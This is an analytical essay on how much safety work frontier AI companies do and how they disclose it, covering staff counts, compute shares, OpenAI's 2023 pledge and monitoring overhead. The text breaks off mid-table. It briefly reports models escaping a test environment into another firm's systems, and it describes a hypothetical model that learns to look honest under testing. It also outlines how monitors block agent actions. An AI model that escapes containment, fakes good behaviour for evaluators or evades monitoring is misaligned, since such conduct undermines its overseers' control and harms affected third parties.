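# Whether AI Companies Do Enough Safety Work, and How Little They Disclose About It

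## The claim and what "safety work" covers

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. Most of its technical staff do capabilities work, which makes the models more powerful or useful. Some do safety work, whose main purpose is to reduce harm from AI systems. They test models for dangerous abilities, build filters against misuse and study why a model sometimes acts against its developers' intentions. Critics say the companies do too little safety work. The companies reply that outside estimates of it are too low, but most publish no figures for the staff, money or computing power they devote to it.

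Nine developers matter most here. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are American. Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American owner. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers all nine. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the companies' safety practices. In the July 2026 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall.

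A system card, or model card, is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

### The argument, premise by premise

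Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, asked the leading AI developers for figures on their staff, and they declined. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles and other public pages and identified 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies. In a column that Mint carried in March 2026, Olson found the imbalance disturbing and argued that if a columnist has to count safety staff by trawling the web, safety may not be the priority that the companies claim. California made a similar charge when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

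Spelled out, the reasoning behind the charge runs roughly as follows.

1. It is possible to measure safety effort, meaning the staff, money and computing power that a company puts into safety work.
2. What outsiders know of that effort is small.
3. The companies choose to disclose little about it.
4. Silence suggests that there is little to show.
5. What the companies do falls short of what the risk requires.

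Therefore their efforts are inadequate.

Premise 5 is close to being the conclusion, and the other four support it less directly than it seems. Premise 2 concerns only the effort that outsiders can see, and if premise 3 is true, they can't see much. The argument therefore needs premise 4 to connect visible effort to actual effort. Without it, we could conclude from premises 2 and 3 only that we don't know how much the companies do, which is a different complaint about them. Even if we grant all of the first four premises, we learn only that the effort is small. A small effort could still be enough if the risk were slight or the problem easy.

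The first three premises are empirical. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed tracking measures such as how researchers divide their time, which supports premise 1, at least for anyone with access to a company's records. Premise 2 can't be tested without a comparison, because "small" might mean small relative to capabilities work, revenue or what other dangerous industries spend. The word "choose" in premise 3 implies that the companies have the figures, or could get them, and could release them. Anthropic provided some evidence of this in September 2026, when its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power and proposed making such measurements public.

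Premise 4 is also empirical, but it is a claim about evidence. It holds only if companies with a lot to show would usually show it. Premise 5 involves a value judgement. How large the risk is and how far present efforts reduce it are factual questions, though hard ones. How much remaining risk is acceptable, and who may impose it on whom in return for what benefits, are questions of value, so two people could agree on every fact about a company's safety staff and still disagree about premise 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), writing that what people think of Anthropic depends on which parts they care about and on "what you think would be sufficient".

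### Effort, practice, results and disclosure

The word "inadequate" can describe a company's safety effort, practice, results or disclosure. Effort is what the company puts into safety work. Practice is the tests, safeguards, monitoring and release rules that the effort produces. Results are the effects of that practice on how the models behave and on the harm they cause or avoid. Disclosure is what the company tells the public, not what it tells a regulator or a contracted evaluator in confidence.

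According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a finished model is a safety practice, and probably an expensive one, but it would not show up in a count of safety staff.

Some invented companies illustrate the mismatches. At Alder, a fifth of the staff work on safety. They test each model for two months and have twice persuaded the chief executive to delay a release. But Alder's system cards are only three pages long, because its lawyers fear lawsuits and its security team does not want to give attackers useful information. A reader who took the lack of detail as a sign of neglect would be wrong about Alder.

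Birch employs a dozen safety staff and has a very good communications department. With every model it publishes a 200-page system card, which consists mostly of automated test scores. It also publishes a well-presented safety framework, but nobody at the company consults it when a launch date is near. Birch would beat Alder on any scorecard that rewarded publication.

Cedar gives a quarter of its research computing power to safety and publishes the figure. Its researchers rely entirely on one method for training honest models, and the method fails. The models learn to look honest when tested, and one of them breaks into another firm's servers. Cedar did a good deal of safety work and hid little of it, but whether it did enough depends on what "enough" means. It can mean as much as anyone could reasonably ask of a company or as much as the problem requires, and critics and companies do not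 always mean the same thing.

An outsider cannot easily tell these companies apart. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, it is difficult to separate poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation when grading them, so a company like Alder might receive a low grade.

### The narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, safety work addresses severe risks from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Much of it is research on alignment, making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The broad sense adds product safety (such as keeping a chatbot from reinforcing a user's delusions), security, and enforcing rules against abusive customers.

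People in the dispute use both senses, often without saying which they mean. Glass.ai's count was broad. The column in Mint explains that it included staff who keep AI tools secure or stop them from harming users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for finding flaws. Anthropic's figures for computing power are based on a category closer to the narrow sense. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation in this category.

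Anthropic told Olson that Glass.ai's estimate materially understated the number of "people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". That category is narrower than the one Glass.ai counted, so it should produce a smaller number. If Anthropic is right, the difference in definitions cannot explain the gap, and Glass.ai must have missed people whose public profiles do not reveal what they work on. Without a figure from Anthropic, nobody outside the company can check this.

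The Future of Life Institute's survey asked the companies to make another distinction, between "immediate product safety" and forward-looking research. This resembles the distinction between the broad and narrow senses, but it sorts work by when it helps rather than by how bad the harm would be. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is immediate product safety, but it is also work on a severe risk. Z.ai was the only company to answer with a number. It reported a Safety Center of ten or more technical staff who work on immediate product safety. All of them do safety work in the broad sense, but the number who do it in the narrow sense could be as low as zero, depending on what the filters are for.

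### Hard cases

A raw language model only continues a text. Developers turn it into an assistant that follows instructions partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse requests for bomb-making help, and it also makes the model something customers will pay for. The institute's survey lists the technique under product safety, but a company could just as fairly count most of the cost as product development.

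For such cases, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes testing whether research improves safety relative to capabilities, instead of raising both together. Anomaly detection, which lets a system recognise unfamiliar inputs, passes because researchers can improve it without much effect on general capability. Most instruction training would fail, although the part that teaches refusals does better. *Safetywashing* (2024), named after the practice of presenting advances in capability as progress in safety, urges developers to claim improved safety only where it has improved relative to capabilities. The test works well for finished research but is harder to apply to a budget, because it depends on the work's effects, which nobody knows when the money is spent. A company can apply the usual criterion, "main purpose", because it knows its own purposes, but outsiders have to take its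 word for them.

Filtering harmful requests is easier to classify. It is always safety work in the broad sense, and it is also safety work in the narrow sense when the filter targets something like help with a biological weapon. The only difficulty is accounting for the two kinds separately, because a single team may build both.

Securing model weights is harder to classify. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief could strip out the safeguards, so protecting the weights reduces a severe risk. But the weights are also the company's most valuable trade secret, and a company with no interest in safety would still protect them. It seems fair to count only the protection that goes beyond what a company would need for commercial reasons. Outsiders can rarely measure any of it. Companies seldom disclose what they spend on securing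 weights, so the Future of Life Institute left that spending out of its assessment.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Their findings can help with safety, for example by revealing that a model is planning to deceive, or improve the product by explaining why the model keeps failing at arithmetic. ITPro described an agreement under which researchers from the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training for both debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. There is no obvious rule for dividing that work between safety and capabilities.

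The last case is an engineer whose job is partly safety. Anthropic told Olson that safety at the company is "not siloed into one function", which, if true, means that many such people work there. In its survey, the institute told companies to count each person once, by primary team. Suppose a hundred engineers on product teams each spend 40 per cent of their time on safety. They do as much safety work as forty full-time people, but none of them are counted. The rule can also overcount, because a member of a safety team counts as a full safety worker even if she spends half her week on a product launch.

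### How the definition moves the figure

Together, these choices can greatly change how much safety work a company appears to do. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff. Thirty study severe risks from advanced AI, and twenty do interpretability research that is equally useful for safety and debugging. Forty build filters against ordinary abuse, thirty work in security, and eighty train models to follow instructions. Another 200 engineers each spend a fifth of their time on safety.

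| What counts as safety work | Full-time equivalents | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Research on severe risks only | 30 | 3% |
| Also dual-purpose interpretability | 50 | 5% |
| Also filters and security | 120 | 12% |
| Also the engineers' part-time work | 160 | 16% |
| Also instruction training | 240 | 24% |

The share rises eightfold from the top row to the bottom, even though nobody has changed jobs. A critic could accurately quote the top row, and a press officer the bottom one.

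Real figures have the same weakness. Anthropic disclosed that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. It called the figure conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. A rival that counted such work as safety would report a higher share for the same activity. Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Press coverage can also change the label. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the computing power as going to "safety monitoring", which covers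 much less than alignment, interpretability and evaluation.

Whether monitoring counts as safety work could substantially change a company's total. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At that rate, a job that needs 100 units of computing power uses 120 with monitoring. Before any safety research is counted, safety's share of that total is a sixth if monitoring is safety work, and zero if it is an operating expense, like a factory's smoke alarms.

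How people separate safety work from capabilities work depends on their purpose. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that would let governments or companies limit the computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the limit, so they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work. They also accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Their approach makes sense for a limit, but using the same definition to measure safety effort would underestimate it.

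Companies also do work that is neither capabilities work nor safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a sample disclosure for a company under such a limit, in which capabilities research uses 20 per cent of computing power and serving customers uses 51 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent would have to cover safety and anything else the company runs.

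## How many people work on safety

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. Both remarks rest on Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson acknowledges that the count is rough, so we need to know which of her conclusions would still hold if it were badly wrong.

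### How Glass.ai counted

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who seemed to do safety-related work. According to the column in Mint, it gave the companies the benefit of the doubt by including people with generic titles, such as "member of technical staff", if they might work on safety.

Some of the column's choices probably made its count too high. It describes the 373 people as working full time on safety, but they include temporary fellows and bug-bounty hunters. Bounty hunters don't have to be employees, so a few of the 373 may not belong among the 11,000.

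Other errors make the count too low. Glass.ai could not find people who have no public profile, or whose profile does not mention safety. Staff who guard against hackers or study biological weapons may have good reason to describe their jobs vaguely. Olson accepts that the count probably misses relevant staff at each firm, but nobody outside the companies can say how many, or whether they outnumber the people it wrongly includes.

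The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, with 119 safety staff. That is nearly a third of the total and leaves 254 for the other three companies together. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took a headcount of about 5,300 from the company's registration filing. The 119 would be 2.2 per cent of that, but the percentage would mix figures from different dates, since the headcount is for 30 September, more than six months after Olson's column appeared.

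Comparing the share of each company's staff who work on safety could be misleading even with figures from the same day. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out that Google's existing sales organisation distributes Gemini, Google's AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic have to hire their own salespeople. If all three had the same number of safety researchers and the same number of engineers, Google DeepMind would show the highest share only because its salespeople are employed elsewhere in Google.

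### How wrong the count could be

Taken at face value, 373 of 11,000 is 3.4 per cent. If Glass.ai missed as many people as it found, only half of the employees are technical, and technical staff are the fairer comparison, the share would be about 14 per cent. These assumptions are guesses, but they give some idea of how far the figure could move.

| Assumption | Safety staff | Staff compared | Share |
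|---|---|---|---|
| The count as published | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff | 746 | 11,000 | 6.8% |
| Only technical staff in the comparison | 373 | 5,500 | 6.8% |
| Both | 746 | 5,500 | 13.6% |

The last two rows favour the companies because they exclude non-technical employees from the total but not from the safety staff. Other corrections could lower the share. Glass.ai counted safety work in the broad sense. If only half of the 373 people it counted work on severe risks from advanced AI, the share in the narrow sense falls to 1.7 per cent, before adding anyone Glass.ai missed.

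In every row of the table, a large majority of the staff at these companies do something other than safety work. Even on the most generous assumptions, more than six in seven do. For safety staff to make up a fifth of all employees, Glass.ai would have to have missed about five in six of the people who work on safety. That is not impossible, but it would be a much bigger error than the companies have publicly claimed.

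The phrase "rounding error" might fit 3.4 per cent, but it hardly fits 13.6 per cent, which is about one employee in seven. The comparison to a single flight also fails if the count doubles, since 746 people probably wouldn't fit on one plane.

Olson compares safety roles with the money going into making systems more powerful, but the other 10,600 or so employees include salespeople, recruiters, lawyers and accountants. Even a better count of safety staff would not show how safety work compares with capabilities work, because that also requires a count of the people who do capabilities work, which Glass.ai did not supply. The ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff must be lower than the 28 to 1 calculated from the raw figures, perhaps much lower.

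### What the companies answered

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own figures. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. A Google DeepMind spokeswoman said safety had always been a top priority and that an "extensive team" contributed to it across the company. xAI did not respond, according to the column in Mint.

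These replies are hard to assess because they contain no quantities. A large and growing team can still be a small part of a company that is growing faster. Anthropic's chief executive was no more specific six months later, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them (Amodei, 2026). Some readers would take that to mean 10 per cent, and others something closer to half.

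In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to list the teams that focus primarily on technical safety research and to give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers in each. Five companies, not including xAI, returned the survey. The answers the institute published contain only one number, Z.ai's "10+".

OpenAI named the heads of two safety groups and listed eight "subteams and projects". These included interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help cause severe harm) and work against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability and safeguards teams, its frontier red team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), "and more". Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. Google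 DeepMind appears to have skipped the question, although it answered others in the same part of the survey.

A list of teams is some evidence of effort, because it shows that the work has managers and a place in the organisation, which is more than we know about xAI. But a team may have three members or ninety. OpenAI's list also doesn't separate teams from projects, so several entries may cover the same people.

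### Whether embedded work can be counted

Anthropic replied that safety is embedded across its key teams. This is a fair objection to Glass.ai's method and to the institute's rule of counting people by primary team, since both can miss engineers who do safety work part of the time.

The difficulty of counting safety staff is a weaker reason for Anthropic not to publish its own figure. Anthropic objected that 119 was materially too low a count of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Such people are easy to count, whichever team they are on, because their managers know what they do. And to make that objection, Anthropic must have had at least a rough idea of the right number.

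People who split their time between safety and other work are harder to count. A company could ask managers to estimate how much of each person's time goes to safety, add up the fractions and publish a range. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed tracking researchers' time in much the same way. The estimates would be imprecise, and managers might round up if they thought their bosses wanted a high total. Still, Anthropic published a percentage for computing power, even though some of that work also served two purposes. It could do the same for staff, or publish the number of people in the teams it named to the institute and call that a minimum.

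Embedded work could plausibly double or triple a low estimate of safety staffing, but to add much more it would have to take up a large part of most engineers' time. If safety takes 10 per cent of all working time at the four companies, that would be 1,100 full-time equivalents on Glass.ai's figures, or 727 more than it found. If embedded staff spend a fifth of their time on safety, the companies would need about 3,600 of them to make up the difference, roughly a third of all the employees Glass.ai did not count. That seems a lot for companies with so many people in sales and administration. If safety takes 10 per cent of technical staff's time only, and we again assume that there are 5,500 technical staff, about 900 embedded engineers would be enough.

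It is unclear whether embedding is a good way to organise safety work. An engineer who builds a feature is well placed to see how it could go wrong, while a separate safety team may hear about it only when it is nearly finished. But when a launch is late, the engineer can easily give up the day a week she keeps for safety, and she may have no safety manager to object. A count of full-time equivalents would not show which effect is larger, but it would distinguish a company where a thousand engineers each spend a day a week on safety from one where they each took an hour's training course.

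### Staff transfers at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic released some numbers on staff moving to safety work, but not the total number working on it. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely, and included the staff moves among several measures that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that handle pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and inference (running the finished models). The company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The moves coincided with a delay of at least six weeks in training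 its next model.

Moving engineers from capabilities work to safety is better evidence of a company's effort than a statement about its priorities, because engineers who can train frontier models are expensive and their old teams have to manage without them. Each transfer also leaves one fewer person working on capabilities and one more on safety.

But the size of a transfer is not enough to tell how many people worked on safety before it, or whether the company is repairing serious neglect or adding to an already large effort. Another hundred people would increase Anthropic's safety staff by 84 per cent if it had 119, as Glass.ai estimated in March, but by only a sixth if it had 600. The transfer is modest relative to the whole company, at just under 2 per cent of its 5,300 people.

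The transfers make the March estimate look odd, because the two groups together are larger than the entire safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic. The company may have more than doubled its safety staff in a few weeks, or Glass.ai may have missed a great many people, as Anthropic said. The categories may also differ, because the new projects include a good deal of security work. Mathur describes restricted computing clusters that should make it harder to steal the company's model weights and underlying technology. Some of that protection is commercial, so counting everyone who works on the clusters as safety staff would be generous.

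The effect of the transfers also depends on how long they last. If the engineers go back to their old teams once training starts in January, Anthropic's shift toward safety work will have been temporary. If they stay, the company may hire replacements for the teams they left, and the balance between safety and capabilities could gradually return to where it was.

To announce that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects, Anthropic had to decide which projects count as safety work and who is joining them. Counting the employees already on those projects should not be much harder, which strengthens the case for publishing the total, whatever it is.

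### What job postings reveal

AI companies that don't disclose how many people they employ on safety still publish their job openings. Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at the leading developers in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. They were the largest category at both companies, while research made up only 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

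The analysis has no separate figure for safety, but its other figures give a rough upper limit on OpenAI's openings for safety researchers. OpenAI had 21 open roles connected with designing its own chips, which were 3 per cent of its listings, so it had about 700 listings in all. About 50 of those were for research. If safety researchers fall under research, OpenAI was advertising for at most about 50 of them, and probably fewer, since some of the research roles were surely for capabilities. This limit doesn't cover safety jobs in engineering, security or policy, which would fall into other categories.

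Job listings also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a posting for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 open roles could already be large or might not exist yet. Postings also miss people who change jobs inside a company. For example, Anthropic's careers page would not have shown the more than 100 people who moved into safety work there in November.

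The postings do show where the companies expected to grow, which affects how we should read any later headcount. If a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, hires 500 salespeople and ten safety researchers, its safety staff grows by a fifth but falls from 5 to about 4 per cent of all employees. A critic could accurately report the fall, and the company could accurately report the growth. To inform the public, a company would therefore need to publish the number of safety staff, the total number of employees and some breakdown of everyone else.

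### How much a headcount can tell us

Even a perfect headcount would measure effort, not results. Olson's column in Mint gives two examples of small efforts that attracted a lot of attention. One person was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for the model. At Google DeepMind, a company of about 4,000, a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the work on protein folding that brought its chief executive a Nobel Prize. The second example also shows that a very small team can solve a very hard problem, so 373 people might achieve a great deal.

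The comparison with protein folding may offer the companies only a limited defence. Protein folding had a clear test of success, because researchers could check a predicted structure against a measured one. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model will behave well in new situations. Some safety work also requires more labour as the product grows. For example, someone has to investigate suspicious accounts, and a company with ten times as many customers will probably have more of them, however brilliant its researchers are.

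AI is also making headcount less informative. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and in the third quarter the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the figures come from a company that was trying to sell shares. Still, a safety engineer can presumably build and run more tests in 2026 than in 2024.

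If AI helps everyone equally, safety's share of the work stays the same, but it may help capabilities researchers more. Claude is good at writing code to make a model faster, and the engineer can check the result by timing it. Deciding whether a model's good behaviour in a test is genuine takes more human judgement, and researchers would still have to check an AI system's opinion. Capabilities work could then grow faster than safety work even if the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff stayed constant. The opposite could happen if the company gave its safety researchers far more computing power to run AI systems of their own. A count of employees would not show either change.

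## How much money and computing power go to safety

Safety researchers need computing power to train experimental models, test finished ones and run AI agents that do research for them. Capabilities researchers also want the specialised chips that provide it, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so how a company divides the chips is some evidence of its priorities. This division should also be easier to check than staff time, because a data centre can log which job each chip was running. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called computing power one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. So far, though, the companies have given outsiders very little information that they could verify.

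### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem ("compute" means computing power). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

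OpenAI's pledge covered only the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, not anything it acquired later. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which readers could easily have taken to mean a lasting share. OpenAI promised the computing power to the problem, not only to the new team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute. Work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT would be in addition to this.

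The announcement did not specify how OpenAI would spread the computing power over the four years, and one person familiar with the team's work said that nobody had told its members (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The promise could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If the chips OpenAI had secured could supply 100 units of computing power a year, safety work would get 80 units over four years under the first reading and 20 under the second.

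The team lasted ten months. Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about six anonymous sources, that it never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra GPUs in between, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

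This is good evidence that the team was short of chips. The sources were anonymous, and most research teams would like more GPUs than they get, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise as written. If the promise meant 5 per cent a year, the team could have received its full first-year allocation and still had far less than 20 per cent. Computing power that other teams used on the same problem would also count towards the promise. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that some staff moved to similar projects elsewhere in OpenAI, although a former employee told Goldman that nearly half of those working on long-term safety had left by August.

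Still, the promise's vagueness does not excuse OpenAI. The company had to divide up its chips every quarter, so if it meant to keep the promise, it needed to decide each time what the promise required. Kahn's source said there was never a clear metric.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike's posts. They thanked him, said that safety work had to increase with the stakes of each new model, and favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on future ones. That is a defensible approach to safety research, but it is not a response to the complaint about missing GPUs.

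Later that summer Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. He also said that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, would get early access to OpenAI's next model, as Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported. The 20 per cent commitment differed from the promise of July 2023, though Altman presented them as the same. It covered all safety efforts, including the work on current products that the original announcement had treated as additional. OpenAI could have met much of it by counting work it was already doing.

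An outsider checking either version would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had, which jobs it ran, and which of those jobs it counted as safety. Outside researchers can now estimate the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI use for research and for running their models. But the size of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or testing one for dangerous abilities.

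### Anthropic's 6 and 12 per cent

Anthropic put safety's share of its research computing power at about 6 per cent for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12 per cent for the research and development that AI itself carried out, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

The press reports that called this work "safety monitoring" also misreported the numbers. Ghaffary and Scripps News both gave a range of 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources. But the 6 per cent is a share of the computing power used for all AI research and development, and the 12 per cent is a share of the computing power used for one part of it. Neither is a share of the company's total computing power, much of which presumably goes to serving customers.

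Safety's share of a company's total computing power can be meaningfully smaller than its share of research computing power. In the sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen drew up for a company under no limits, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of all computing power. If such a company divided its research the way Anthropic did in July, safety work would take about 4 per cent of the total. The sample's figures are invented, and Anthropic's own division between research and customers could be quite different.

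If the overall total includes the research carried out by AI, that research can't have used much more than half of the research computing power, because devoting 12 per cent of half the power to safety would already account for the whole 6 per cent. If it used a quarter, 4 per cent of the rest went to safety. If AI's part then grew from a quarter to half, with the 12 and the 4 unchanged, the overall safety share would rise from 6 to 8 per cent without anyone at Anthropic deciding to give safety a higher priority. Claude is doing more of the company's research every month, so a rise of this kind is quite likely, and it would be easy to mistake for a change of policy.

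A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units of computing power a week and capabilities research uses 94. If a big training run ends and capabilities research drops to 54 units, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 per cent with no extra safety experiments. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. A year of them would largely remove this problem.

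Anthropic classed dual-purpose work as capability work, so the 6 per cent is a minimum if it applied the rule properly. The maximum is unknown because it is unclear how much work the rule affected. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, but until they report, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account.

Even a good audit might not measure such a small share accurately. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job's GPU-hours, user, model and data, and publish the totals. With extra safeguards, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if a company was trying to cheat. That would be accurate enough to enforce a deep cut in capabilities research, which is the scheme's purpose. But if they mean 6 per cent of all computing power, the error would be at least as large as the entire share Anthropic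 reported for safety.

### What OpenAI moved, and where it went

OpenAI's figures for 2026 mostly describe changes. In July, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. In August, OpenAI slowed some of its training. "We've shifted a lot of compute," Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes. According to press reports, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power from training new models to safety work.

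If Chen's figure is right, the shift is large. A company that gives up a tenth of its computing power will train its next model later or make it smaller. But the figure doesn't show what share safety had before or has now. If safety had 2 per cent before, it would now have between 7 and 12 per cent, and OpenAI would have been neglecting it until very recently. If it had 15 per cent, it would now have at least 20. The shift would also be much smaller if the percentage referred only to computing power for training. If training used 40 per cent of OpenAI's chips, a tenth of that would be 4 per cent of the total.

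Computing power taken from a risky project doesn't necessarily go to safety. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved it into higher-security environments. In the following week the GPUs allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

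These numbers imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The restrictions freed about 15 per cent of the total. Other models took up roughly 13 of those 15 points, and only about 2 left the analysed workloads. Some of the other models' use may have been safety work, since OpenAI said it was running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. On its own, the 59.2 per cent figure would make the slowdown at OpenAI look much larger than it was, and it doesn't show what safety gained.

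### Monitoring and research

OpenAI's best-known recent figure, the 20 per cent overhead for its new monitoring system, is for computing power used to run the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the company's exact wording, "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". The system covers every use of Astra, as well as training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, can use tools. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing power goes to this monitored work. If the share is a tenth, monitoring uses about 2 per cent of the total, and if it is half, about 10 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is separate from the 2023 pledge, which was for research and had a different denominator.

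OpenAI's monitoring sounds useful because it could prevent another break-in. One program reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and others watch the model's internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff can't clear it in that time. The monitoring is much less likely to teach researchers how to build a model that wouldn't try to break in, although the suspicious cases it collects may help them.

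Anthropic's monitoring shows why spending on monitoring should be counted separately from spending on alignment research. In August, its online monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. If Anthropic doubled its number of agents, it would presumably need to spend about twice as much on monitoring to stay as safe as before. Its monitoring costs would grow fastest when it was using AI most heavily for capabilities work. A company could then truthfully report record spending on safety without giving its alignment researchers any additional resources.

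The published percentages therefore can't go on a single scale.

| Figure | Percentage of what | What the computing power is for |
|---|---|---|
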